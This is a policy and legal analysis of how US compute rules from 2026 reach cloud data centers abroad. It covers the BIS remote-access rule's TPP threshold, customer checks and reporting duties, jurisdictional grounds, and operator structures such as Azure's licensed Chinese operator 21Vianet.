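# Cloud Providers Between Host-State Law and Home-State AI Compute Rules

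## Why governments look to cloud providers, and how two states' laws reach one data center

A cloud provider is a company that fills data centers with computers and rents out their use over a network. Three US firms, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, lead the market; the main Chinese providers are Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) often rent computing power from these companies, so governments have begun to see them as a way to enforce limits on who may use powerful AI chips. A compute rule is any legal limit or duty on supplying or using large amounts of AI computing power. Provider-based enforcement means making cloud companies check, refuse, record or report customers so that those customers obey the rule.

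A provider with a data center abroad also has to obey the host country's law. That law may conflict with the compute rule so that the provider cannot obey both.

### What a cloud provider sells

Training an AI model means adjusting it repeatedly until its output fits the training data, which takes a very large number of multiplications and additions. AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), are chips specialized for this arithmetic. A 2023 US executive order, which has since lapsed, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for a training run. A good accelerator of that year performed roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a run of that size would take about 3,200 years on one chip and under six weeks on 30,000 chips running without a pause.

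According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the data centers behind advanced models house tens of thousands of accelerators, and with the technology of that year a large training run needed its chips in one place. The chips sit close together because they keep exchanging intermediate results during the run. Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less computing per request, but a popular service has a great many requests to answer.

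Few companies can pay upfront for the land, power supply, cooling and chips. The usual alternative is infrastructure as a service, in which the provider keeps the machines running and the customer logs in remotely, loads its own code and data, and pays for what it uses. Providers group their data centers into "cloud regions", each named after a nearby city, and a developer must choose the region that will host its work (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024, *Compute North vs. Compute South*). A later count by Oxford researchers, reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, found 225 such regions. Of these, 132 had AI accelerators. They were spread over 33 countries, only 24 of which had infrastructure for training.

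A company in one country can therefore train a model in a second country on machines owned by a firm from a third. Export controls are poorly suited to this kind of remote access, in which a customer uses chips over a network without taking possession of them. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) traces the problem to a definition of "export" that dates from a time of physical shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office in the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, advised in 2009 that a provider of computing capacity is not the exporter of what its customers produce with it and send abroad. In 2014 it added that letting someone use software in the cloud, without a download, does not count as exporting the software. Neither opinion considered AI. From 2022 BIS began to restrict shipments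 of high-end GPUs to China and some other countries, but companies there could generally still rent the same chips in countries that needed no license to buy them. BIS (2026) announced controls on remote access in November 2026 because, it said, data centers in third countries could otherwise be used to get around the shipping limits.

### From four roles to four acts

The idea of giving providers a formal role in AI regulation comes mostly from Heim and colleagues. They argued that frontier AI development happens mostly inside private companies, and that regulators depend on reports from those companies, which have growing reasons to distort them. A provider is independent of the developer, at least when the two are separate firms. It serves several developers at once, and its billing records already show which customers use large amounts of computing. There are also far fewer large providers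 than banks. Companies in other industries already play a similar role. Airlines verify passengers' identities and turn some away at the gate, and banks check customers and keep records under anti-money-laundering rules.

Heim and colleagues gave providers four roles. As a securer, the provider protects models and data against theft and attack. As a record keeper, it collects and keeps information about who used how much computing power. As a verifier, it actively checks the customer's identity, the kind of work the customer is running, and whether the customer's statements to the regulator are true. As an enforcer, it limits or withdraws computing power from customers who break the rules. They treat reporting to a government as separate from all four roles, since a provider may keep records for years and hand them over only when it receives a warrant.

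Heim and colleagues judged that providers could easily cut off an account, and that this was already common in 2024. They also thought it feasible for providers to check the identity of the few customers who buy computing at very large scale, and to tell a large training run from other work using billing information and basic technical data. But a provider could not establish which data went into a model, or which safety tests its developer ran, without looking at the customer's own code and data. A customer could also split a run among several providers to stay below a threshold. Heim and colleagues thought this would be difficult if the threshold were just above the computing used to train existing models, because the next generation usually needs about ten times as much and the customer would have to find more than ten willing providers. Their argument assumes that computing use keeps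 growing at that rate with each generation.

Their paper is a proposal, and it says openly that it does not work through the law of other countries. For that purpose the four roles are also a little too broad, because a foreign law rarely prohibits "verification" as such. It prohibits, say, sending a customer's file to a foreign ministry. Four acts are easier to hold against a statute:

1. Check the customer. The provider finds out who the customer is, who owns it and, where the rule requires, what it will do with the service. Banks call this a know-your-customer (KYC) check. It is the core of the verifier role.
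2. Refuse or stop service. The provider declines a contract, caps the amount of computing, or closes an account, as in the enforcer role.
3. Record and report. The provider keeps records of customers and their use and gives them to an authority, either on a schedule or on demand. This joins record keeping to the separate duty of reporting, because a dispute between two states tends to start when the records leave the building.
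4. Admit inspectors. The provider lets officials, or auditors acting for them, examine its premises, machines or books.

The last act comes from a different part of the same paper, where Heim and colleagues argue that if regulators are to rely on providers, someone must also check the providers, through investigations and spot checks. They see the greatest need where the provider and the AI developer are one firm or close partners, since both then gain from a false report. The list omits the securer role because providers already protect their customers' systems for commercial reasons, and two governments seldom quarrel over security measures.

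Staff at a provider's headquarters can read a customer's ownership papers and, if they control the software, close an account on another continent. But inspectors have to go to the machines, and one state's officials have no right to inspect machines in another state without that state's consent.

### Grounds on which a state claims authority

International law recognizes several grounds on which a state may apply its law to a person or event. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) applies two of them to data centers.

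The first basis for jurisdiction is territory. A state may regulate what happens within its borders, and also conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects there. Territory gives the clearest claim over a data center because the building, the power line, most of the staff and the local business license are all in the host country.

The nationality principle lets a state regulate its nationals, including companies, wherever they act. The United States can regulate how Microsoft operates a server in Brazil because Microsoft is a US company. Richardson and colleagues describe the operator of a data center as a "jurisdictional hook", a legal basis for a government to claim authority over something otherwise outside its jurisdiction. Both the United States and China have laws that compel their own companies to hand over data wherever it is stored.

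Nationality leaves a gap, however, because large companies commonly do business abroad through subsidiaries, and a subsidiary formed under Malaysian law is a Malaysian company. A government that wants to reach the subsidiary can give orders to the parent, which owns the shares and usually chooses the directors, or it can write the rule to cover foreign companies under domestic control. Some US sanctions do the latter. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* warns that Treasury rules may prohibit certain exports from abroad by "U.S.-owned or controlled entities". Control of a subsidiary is thus a third ground in practice, though it can also be seen as an indirect form of nationality. This ground weakens as the parent's share shrinks, and it may disappear where the local company is independent and only licenses the technology.

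The fourth ground, jurisdiction based on the item itself, is peculiar to export control, and the United States relies on it more than any other country. US regulations apply to US-origin items "wherever located", so they still cover a chip that left the country years ago and has since been resold. They also cover some foreign-made products. A product falls under the rules if controlled US parts make up more than 25 percent of its value for most destinations, or more than 10 percent for the rest, and for certain goods there is no minimum. A chip from a foreign factory can also count as the "direct product" of US technology if the factory, or an essential piece of its equipment, is itself the product of specified US technology, and if the chip is going to particular countries or users. This matters because Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, is American, while TSMC, which makes most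 of them, is Taiwanese. An accelerator can go from Taiwan to a data center in Asia without entering the United States and still be subject to US rules.

Even when the rules apply, whether anyone needs a license depends on the chip, the destination, the user and the use. BIS also states that complying with the US regulations does not relieve a company of any obligation under foreign law.

*Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Hawkins and colleagues that sorts a country's hold over computing power in nearly the same way, by the territory where the data center stands, the nationality of the provider, and the nationality of the firm that sold the accelerators. Many governments have the first without the other two, because American companies control so much of the computing outside the United States. Richardson and colleagues collected 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries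 outside the United States. US companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent by investment value, and 56 percent of the value among projects that mentioned AI. Chinese companies operated 8 percent of the projects and 5 percent of the value. These figures are rough. Investment is a proxy for computing power, the researchers could not identify an operator for more than half the projects, Chinese projects are probably undercounted, and collection ended in the third quarter of 2024. Even if the error is large, US law would still reach a great deal of foreign computing.

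A state can have a legal claim over a data center without being able to control it. Richardson and colleagues say control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments. Lehdonvirta and colleagues think the state where the machines are located is better placed than one that legislates from a distance, because other states may contest the distant state's laws. That seems right for anything that needs physical presence, since the host's police can enter the building and its regulator can withdraw a license. But a distant state can fine the parent company or prosecute its managers at home, and if it controls the supply of chips, it can withhold the next shipment.

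### Three states, and three invented sites

The home state makes the compute rule and claims authority over the provider, its parent company or the chips. It need not be where the provider has its headquarters. For example, the United States may be a home state for a French provider that uses American chips. The host state is where the data center is located and where its local operator holds its license. The customer state is where the customer, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters.

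Two of these can be the same country, but they often differ. The customer state is easy to overlook because no part of the data center is there. It matters because a compute rule may depend on where the customer comes from, and because the customer state can claim jurisdiction over the customer based on nationality. It may also be able to act against the provider's other business within its borders, and it may have a blocking law, which forbids people or companies to comply with specified foreign laws or orders.

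Three invented sites show how the pieces combine.

| Site | Operator | Home state | Host state | Customer state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | US provider, in its own data center | United States | Malaysia | China |
| B | Licensed local operator, using US technology | United States | China | Usually China |
| C | US provider, in its own data center | United States | An EU member state | Any |

At Site A, a US provider owns and runs a data center in Malaysia, and one of its large customers has its headquarters in China. The United States can claim authority through the provider's nationality, the provider's control of any Malaysian subsidiary, and the chips. Malaysia can claim authority because the data center is on its territory. China's only link to the site is the customer. The chips may well have arrived lawfully, since BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026)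 requires a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia but exempts companies with a US parent if certain reports are made. The dispute is then over whether the provider must check the customer and whether it may keep serving it.

Site B is a cloud service in China under an American brand. A licensed local operator runs it. This Chinese company holds the permits, signs the contracts with customers, and uses the American firm's technology under an agreement. Microsoft's Azure service in China works this way. China has jurisdiction through both its territory and the operator's nationality. US law can reach only the technology, any chips subject to US rules, and the American firm that licenses its name and software. If Washington orders that firm to close an account, the firm may be unable to do so.

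At Site C, a US provider runs its own data center in a member state of the European Union. The US government wants records about a customer there, but nobody has asked the provider to cut the customer off. The provider's staff in the United States may be able to copy the files within minutes, but European law may prohibit the transfer even if US law requires it.

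## List what the home state's rule demands

The United States is the home state at all three invented sites, and its main compute rule has been in force since November 19, 2026. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which binds companies immediately, though the agency is taking comments and may still change the text. The comment period runs to January 19, 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule adds section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations, the US rulebook for exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS, whose licensing officers will apply the rule, credits its drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

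Following Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", BIS now uses "super intelligence", or "SI", where earlier regulations used "artificial intelligence". An "advanced SI semiconductor" is an ordinary AI accelerator, and no duty depends on whether a system is superintelligent.

### How a rule about chips reaches a rental

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Renting out a chip is not obviously any of these, and in opinions from 2009 and 2014, BIS treated it as outside the export regulations. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley reads the new rule as narrowing that position considerably without overturning it.

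The rule avoids the difficulty by using an end-use control, a license requirement that depends on what an item will be used for. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers a covered item needs a license if they have "knowledge" that it will go into a data center, in any country, that provides a significant volume of computing power to certain foreign companies. BIS will review applications case by case.

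Covered items include AI accelerators, the computers that contain them, and the associated software and technology. High-bandwidth memory sold separately is outside this control. The rule sets no minimum share of American content. Morrison Foerster describes section 744.24 as a "see-through" provision, meaning that a controlled American chip stays under the rule after a foreign manufacturer builds it into another product. Under the usual tests, which set the minimum at 10 or 25 percent, a foreign-made server with a few controlled US parts might escape US rules.

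So far the duty falls mainly on whoever ships the chips, but it can also apply to the data center when the chips' use changes. The export regulations define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country, so a transfer can happen without anyone moving the chip. If a data center starts providing large amounts of computing to a Chinese company after the chips arrive, BIS requires a license from the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies even if the person who now has the chips took no part in the original sale.

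The export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, which officials can infer from conscious disregard or willful avoidance of the facts. An operator therefore gains little by never asking who its customers are. BIS also expects data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. The rule's legal form is a license requirement for hardware, but this expectation results in a KYC check.

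The standard applies at the time of each transaction. A chip seller who made reasonable inquiries and had no sign of a Chinese tenant would not break the rule if one arrived a year later, but the operator who accepted the tenant might. Sellers will probably write the restriction into their contracts to protect themselves, which would give the operator a duty to its supplier as well as to BIS.

### From 12,000,000 TPP to a number of chips

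The control applies when a data center provides more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator introduced in 2022, performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832 (989.5 × 16). It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same.

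At 15,832 TPP per H100, a customer crosses the 12,000,000 TPP threshold with the 758th chip, which brings the total to 12,000,656. Customers reach it with fewer of the newer chips. Nvidia's B200 has roughly 36,000 TPP, so 334 of them cross the threshold.

This is a small cluster by the standards of frontier AI. At roughly 10^15 operations a second each, 758 chips running continuously would take more than four years to perform the 10^26 operations in the lapsed US reporting threshold. The rule therefore covers much more than the largest training runs, and BIS says it is concerned with running advanced models as well as training them. Because TPP measures speed and not time, the threshold on its face depends on how much capacity a customer can use at once. A customer renting 800 H100s for a week would exceed it, while one renting 700 for a year would stay below it.

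The rule adds up capacity within a single data center and across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Many cloud regions consist of several buildings that work roughly this way, so a large provider's buildings in one region will probably count together. Putting 400 H100s in each of two linked buildings would not keep a customer under the threshold.

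It is less clear whether several customers count together. In the preamble, which explains the rule before the legal text, BIS describes computing power supplied to "an entity" in one passage and to "companies" in another. Suppose two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 400 H100s in the same building. If the limit applies to each customer, neither exceeds it, but if it applies to all customers from the listed countries combined, the data center does. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and how it aggregates. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing they sell to customers from the listed countries separate from the rest. Until BIS clarifies this, a cautious provider would add the customers together.

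A customer could also split its work among providers whose data centers are not connected. Each provider sees only its own share, and 700 H100s at each of two companies would probably escape the control. The illustrative run on 30,000 chips would need about 40 separate providers, and chips at different providers could not easily exchange intermediate results. Inference is much easier to split because one request does not usually depend on the next.

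At Site A, the US provider in Malaysia has thousands of H100s and rents 600 of them, about 9.5 million TPP, to its Chinese customer. The provider needs no license for this. The customer then asks for another 200, which would bring the total to nearly 12.7 million TPP. The provider must have a license before it switches on the extra capacity, even though the chips are already in the building.

### Whose headquarters count, and for what work

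The restricted customers are companies headquartered in Macau or in a Country Group D:5 country, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Country Group D:5 is the US list of countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, and the United States treats Hong Kong as part of China for export-control purposes.

The ultimate-parent test looks at the company at the top of the ownership chain. A company formed in Singapore counts as Chinese under this test if its Singaporean parent belongs to a group run from Shenzhen. The place of incorporation, the billing address and the nationality of the staff are not decisive. A provider that checks only the company named on the contract can miss the ultimate parent that triggers the rule.

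BIS's due-diligence duty is broader than its license requirement. A Thai start-up in which a Chinese fund owns 15 percent has no Chinese ultimate parent, so the license requirement would not normally apply. BIS still expects the provider to discover the shareholding, because it may indicate control that the company chart does not show. Similarly, when Chinese founders have moved a firm to Singapore, the provider has to decide whether the headquarters really moved.

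The words "direct or indirect" and "to or for" extend the control to arrangements with a middleman. A Malaysian reseller might rent 1,000 H100s in its own name and let a company in Beijing use them. The provider then supplies computing power indirectly to the Beijing company, regardless of who owns the reseller. Indirect access is much harder to detect, because the provider has a contract only with the reseller. The provider would need either a promise that the reseller checks its own customers or a right to see who they are.

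Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the posts a social media user sees next, are exempt. BIS says they do not pose the same national security threat. The exemption matters because large Chinese retailers and social media companies have a commercial reason to rent accelerators near their foreign users.

It also makes the provider's task harder. A provider can learn from ownership papers who the parent is, but not whether the customer is training a recommender or a language model. Heim and colleagues thought providers could spot a large training run, but telling two kinds of model apart is probably harder. The customer can also put the same chips to another use overnight. A provider that relies on the exemption will want at least a written statement from the customer, and perhaps technical monitoring.

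### Services that began before the rule

If a data center was already providing computing above the threshold to companies from the listed countries when BIS published the rule, it must obtain a license within 90 days of the effective date to continue. Counting from November 19, 2026, that period ends on February 17, 2027. The wording requires the data center to have the license by then, so a pending application may not be enough. Services that began after publication get no such period.

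BIS says that a data center that continues without a license will "face future export restrictions". This sanction is unusual because it threatens the supply of new chips, rather than imposing a fine for the service. A provider that needs regular upgrades has a strong reason to comply, but one that already has all the chips it wants has less to lose, at least under this provision. A separate 30-day allowance, with its own conditions, covers goods already in transit when the rule took effect.

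BIS also makes claims about the legality of data centers that served Chinese companies in the past, which Morrison Foerster calls significant but contestable. The dispute appears to be over what the older regulations covered. BIS presents the new control as a "logical extension" of an existing license requirement for chips exported "for entities" with headquarters in the listed places. If "for" covers chips that a provider bought to serve a Chinese tenant, some providers needed a license long before November 2026.

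Wiley describes the earlier law differently, saying US export controls did not bar data centers from offering remote access to places that could not have received the chips without a license. The opinions of 2009 and 2014 support this. A provider that relied on them would seem to have a good defense, unless it knew when it bought the chips that they were really meant for a restricted company. Uncertainty about the earlier law still affects decisions now, because a provider applying for a license to continue an old service must describe that service to the agency that may consider it a past violation.

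### The license for five countries

A second part of the rule applies by destination, regardless of who will use the chips. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS chose these countries because it sees a higher risk there that chips sold lawfully to one buyer will be diverted to another. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

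The rule excludes chips going to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and certain reports are made. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Morrison Foerster says the exporter, reexporter or transferor must file them. When a US provider sends its own servers to its Malaysian subsidiary, it files the reports itself. When a server manufacturer ships directly to the data center, the manufacturer files them, presumably with information from the provider.

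The exclusion gives US providers a considerable advantage over local and European competitors, who must apply for a license for the same chips. But BIS applies it only to the five-country requirement, so a US provider can bring chips into Malaysia without a license and still need one under section 744.24 before renting 758 H100s to a Chinese customer.

BIS also says that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Its possible responses include import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower status for the country in the US export-control system. It may also put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List, which bars them from receiving specified US items without a license. A host state that protects a local operator from US demands could therefore lose access to chips for its whole industry.

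### The January 2026 rule on chips sold to China

Site B needs chips inside China, and an earlier rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), governs many of those sales. Since January 15, 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to export certain chips from the United States to users in China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. To qualify, the chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall within these limits.

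An exporter gets this treatment only if it certifies, among other things, that US customers will not have to wait longer for their orders and that the total TPP shipped to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received of the same product. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test samples from each shipment to confirm the chips' performance.

Other conditions concern remote access, and these reach a cloud operator in China. The recipient must have KYC procedures that keep barred parties from using the chips over a network. The barred parties include military and military-intelligence users and companies on the Entity List. The exporter has to obtain information from the recipient, or in some cases from another party to the sale, and give BIS:

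- a description of the recipient's KYC procedures;
- a list of intended remote users of infrastructure as a service who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent's headquarters is there;
- a description of the recipient's physical security.

If the recipient rents out computing, the exporter must also verify that the recipient will control what customers make with the chips. The recipient may not pass on model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) without BIS's authorization or to users the license does not name. It also may not give barred parties remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

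The recipient discloses its information to the exporter, who submits the certification to BIS through its online licensing system. The regulation does not require the recipient to send monthly reports to the U.S. government or hand over each customer's identity documents. The list of remote users is still a large disclosure for a data center in China. Nearly all of its customers are likely to be in China, so a list of the intended ones comes close to a customer list. The certification provisions impose no general duty to update the list as new customers arrive, although BIS could add that condition to a license.

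BIS says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by any methods it considers appropriate. The rule does not specify how BIS would do this inside a Chinese data center. If BIS cannot see the operator's records or visit the site, it will depend on an exporter's account of what a customer has said about its own checks.

The two rules of 2026 also treat ownership and rental differently. Under the January rule, BIS applies a presumption of denial to exports to Chinese-owned companies outside China, such as one that wants to buy H200s for its own data center in Malaysia. If the same company wants to rent those chips from a Malaysian provider, in numbers above the threshold, the November rule provides for case-by-case review.

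### Measures that have lapsed or never took effect

Older summaries of US policy often include two measures that now need careful reading. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of all their foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer's training run could produce a large AI model capable of assisting malicious cyber activity. The proposal would have imposed the identity check directly, whatever the size of the account and even if no chips were shipped.

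Commerce had not finalized its proposed rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that was the basis for its reporting requirement on training runs. A separate 2021 order, which called for identity checks, remained in effect. Unless Commerce finalizes the proposal, it is not binding, and a provider cannot cite it to a host state as a legal duty.

The AI Diffusion Rule got further, since BIS published it in January 2025. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that sorted countries into tiers, and added new controls on some model weights. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds it. Morrison Foerster notes that one important part remains, the "direct product" rule for chips made abroad with US technology. It still applies to advanced computing items whatever their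 destination, so section 744.24 can reach such chips in almost any country.

A bill in Congress would go further than either 2026 rule. Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in mid-January 2026 by an overwhelming majority. The bill then needed to pass the Senate. It lapses if it has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

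The bill would add remote access to the acts that the Export Control Reform Act allows Commerce to regulate. BIS could then require a license for the rental without identifying an export or a change in use. This would strengthen the agency's position if a company argued in court that renting out a chip is not a transfer. The bill could also cover data centers inside the United States. Section 744.24 does not appear to reach a Chinese company that rents, from abroad, a chip that an American firm sold to a data center in Virginia, because the chip has never left the country.

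### Penalties

The Export Control Reform Act provides civil and criminal penalties for violations of the export regulations. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. BIS does not have to prove intent to impose a civil penalty, although under section 744.24 it would still have to show knowledge of the end use. For a willful violation, a court can impose a fine of up to $1 million and sentence an individual to up to 20 years in prison.

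The maximum civil penalty depends heavily on the value of the transaction. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, 758 H100s cost about $22.7 million, so the maximum for one unlicensed shipment would be about $45 million. The maximum for a change in use is less certain, because BIS might value the transaction by the price of the chips or by the rent.

BIS can also revoke licenses and bar a company from taking part in exports from the United States. For an operator with no American assets or staff, these measures are likely to be a more serious threat than a fine, because a fine is hard to collect abroad while a ban on new chips takes effect through American suppliers.

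### The duties sorted by act

The two rules mostly require a provider to check customers and, where necessary, refuse them. The reporting duties are narrower, and much of the reporting goes through the exporter. The export regulations also require the parties to a transaction to keep records for five years, and the November rule amends the part on recordkeeping.

Inspection has the weakest basis. BIS announced no visits to foreign data centers in its summary of the November rule, and the January rule gives no express right of entry. BIS could make access a condition of a license, but its officials would still need the host state's consent to enter. In the table, "listed countries" means the D:5 countries and Macau.

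| Act | Duty | Who must perform it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the customer | Establish headquarters, ultimate parent, and ownership or control from the listed countries | Chip exporter and data center | November 2026 rule |
| Check the customer | Look for indirect users behind resellers | Chip exporter and data center | November 2026 rule |
| Check the customer | Add up TPP across linked data centers | Data center, and exporter when it ships | November 2026 rule |
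| Check the customer | Confirm the use if relying on the recommender exemption | Whoever relies on it | November 2026 rule |
| Check the customer | Operate KYC procedures against barred remote users | Recipient in China or Macau | January 2026 rule |
| Check the customer | Verify the identity of all foreign customers | US provider and its foreign resellers | 2024 proposal |
| Refuse or stop service | Withhold chips or capacity above 12,000,000 TPP without a license | Exporter, owner or operator | November 2026 rule |
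| Refuse or stop service | License or end existing services above the threshold by February 17, 2027 | Data center | November 2026 rule |
| Refuse or stop service | Withhold chips from the five countries without a license or the US-headquarters exclusion | Exporter, reexporter or transferor | November 2026 rule |
| Refuse or stop service | Restrict transfers of model weights and barred parties' access to trained algorithms | Recipient that rents out computing | January 2026 rule |
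| Record and report | Report shipments made under the US-headquarters exclusion | Exporter, reexporter or transferor, to BIS | November 2026 rule |
| Record and report | Describe KYC and physical security, and list intended remote users | Recipient to exporter, then exporter to BIS | January 2026 rule |
| Record and report | Certify US supply, export volume and chip specifications | Exporter, to BIS | January 2026 rule |
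| Record and report | Keep transaction records for five years | Parties to the transaction | General export regulations |
| Record and report | Report foreign customers' training of certain large models | US provider, to Commerce | 2024 proposal |
| Admit inspectors | Have an independent US laboratory test the chips before export | Exporter | January 2026 rule |
| Admit inspectors | Answer BIS's checks on the certifications, with no express right of entry abroad | Exporter, with the recipient's help | January 2026 rule |

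## Find out who operates the data center

Many of the duties in the two 2026 rules fall on "the data center" or "the recipient", and the parties have to work out which company that is. One company may own the building, another may own the chips, a third may run the cloud software, and a fourth may sell to the customer. The brand on the website doesn't reliably show which company does what. An order sent to the wrong company achieves little, because that company may have neither the customer's file nor the means to close the account.

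Five questions usually show who can perform the four acts:

1. Who signs the customer contract? This company can turn a customer down, and the termination clause fixes when it may end the service. The definitions at the start of the terms of service normally name it.
2. Who holds the local permits? The host state's regulator can withdraw them, so the permit holder has the strongest reason to put host law first.
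3. Who verifies identity? It also matters which papers the verifier collects, because proof that a company exists is much less than proof of who owns it.
4. Who holds the encryption keys? Cloud services scramble stored data, and only someone with the key can read it. Customer lists and bills are a separate matter, since the operator can normally read those without a customer's key.
5. Who can switch a customer off? Management software opens accounts, assigns machines and caps how many each customer may use. People with administrator rights over it can cut a customer off, even if their employer has no contract with that customer.

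Inspectors also need someone to let them in, so the fourth act depends on who controls the building.

### Five ways to run a site

The table gives the usual answers for five structures. Individual contracts differ, especially over who holds the keys, and a customer may be able to keep its own keys in all five.

| Structure | Signs the customer contract | Holds local permits | Verifies identity | Holds the keys | Can switch a customer off |
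|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned site | Provider or its subsidiary | Provider's subsidiary | Provider | Provider | Provider, often from headquarters |
| Joint venture | Joint venture | Joint venture | Joint venture | Depends on the agreement | Whichever partner administers the software |
| Licensed local operator | Local operator | Local operator | Local operator | Probably the local operator | Local operator |
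| Rented space | Provider | Landlord for the building, provider for the cloud service | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Reseller | Reseller, sometimes the provider too | Depends on host law | Reseller, unless the provider insists | Provider | Reseller for one user, provider for the reseller's whole account |

The home state is best placed to enforce its compute rules at a wholly owned site such as Site A. There, the US provider decides what its Malaysian subsidiary asks of new customers. The subsidiary's managers are subject to Malaysian law, but headquarters can often act without them.

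In a joint venture, a foreign company and a local one share ownership of the operator. The size of a company's stake doesn't fully show what it controls. An American firm with 49 percent might have a veto over the budget but no administrator password, or the reverse. Someone assessing such a site needs the shareholders' agreement and the technical services agreement, which companies seldom publish.

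Many cloud companies put their own servers in a building that belongs to someone else, which is called colocation. The landlord supplies power, cooling and guards, and usually doesn't know who the tenant's customers are. A cloud company can check and refuse customers almost as well in a rented hall as in one it owns. Inspection is harder because inspectors need the landlord's consent. A landlord under pressure from its own government can also cut the power to the whole hall, but that is too crude a way to enforce a rule about one customer.

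Any of these structures can also include a reseller. If the provider learns that one of the reseller's users is in breach, it may have to ask the reseller to act or close the reseller's whole account, which may serve several hundred other users.

### Why Azure in China has a Chinese operator

Microsoft's cloud service in China, the model for Site B, is a well-documented example of a service run by a licensed local operator. Microsoft's *Azure Go China Playbook*, a guide for companies moving to the service, attributes this arrangement to telecom licensing. Providers of rented computing in China need value-added telecom permits, and only locally registered companies with less than 50 percent foreign investment can apply for them. Microsoft therefore cannot hold the permit through a wholly owned subsidiary.

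Caixin Global's *Microsoft, 21Vianet Extend China Cloud Partnership* (2018) describes the policy behind this in somewhat stricter terms. Beijing largely forbids foreign ownership of telecom infrastructure, and it also bars foreign companies from providing related services because of concern about information security. In 2024 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a pilot that lifts the ownership limit for some data center businesses in parts of Beijing, Shanghai, Hainan and Shenzhen. An American provider might one day use the pilot to run its own site, but Azure has kept its local operator.

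Azure's operator in China is Shanghai Blue Cloud Technology, a wholly owned subsidiary of Beijing 21Vianet Broadband Data Center. Customer contracts use "21Vianet" as the short name for Blue Cloud. The service opened in March 2014. After China introduced a specific license for cloud services, the Internet Resource Collaboration Service license, 21Vianet obtained it "as the operator" in August 2017, according to Microsoft. The license that makes Azure lawful in China therefore belongs to a company in which Microsoft has no disclosed stake.

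Darrow (2017), in *Microsoft Again Claims Most-Favored Cloud Status in China*, reported that Microsoft's chief marketing officer, Chris Capossela, called the arrangement a joint venture with a partner. The contracts, however, describe a license. 21Vianet's *Azure China Marketplace Publisher Agreement* defines Blue Cloud as a company "licensed by Microsoft (China) Co., Ltd., and its Affiliates" to operate and sell Azure within China. The difference matters to a regulator because a shareholder can try to replace the operator's managers, while a licensor can only enforce or end the license.

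The licensor, Microsoft (China) Co., Ltd., is also a company formed in China, so China can claim jurisdiction by nationality over both parties to the license. If the US government ordered Microsoft to end the agreement, the Chinese subsidiary might have to give notice.

### What the operator controls

Customers of Azure in China contract with 21Vianet. Large customers sign a premium agreement, typically for three years, and those who buy on the website accept a standard one. Both agreements include an acceptable use policy, according to 21Vianet's *Legal Information* (2023). A business can also buy through a partner that sets the price and sends the bills, but Microsoft explains that the customer still signs an agreement with 21Vianet. 21Vianet therefore learns the names of customers that an ordinary reseller might hide from it, though it may not know who else those customers allow to use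 the machines.

Microsoft's *Azure in China checklist* limits commercial customers to legal entities in China. Chinese law also requires online services to verify their users' real names, and Microsoft states that a business must show its state-registered business license. The license identifies the company by name, registration number, address and legal representative. It does not list shareholders or show whether the company works for the military, which 21Vianet would need to know under the American rule of January 2026 if it received chips subject to that rule's KYC condition.

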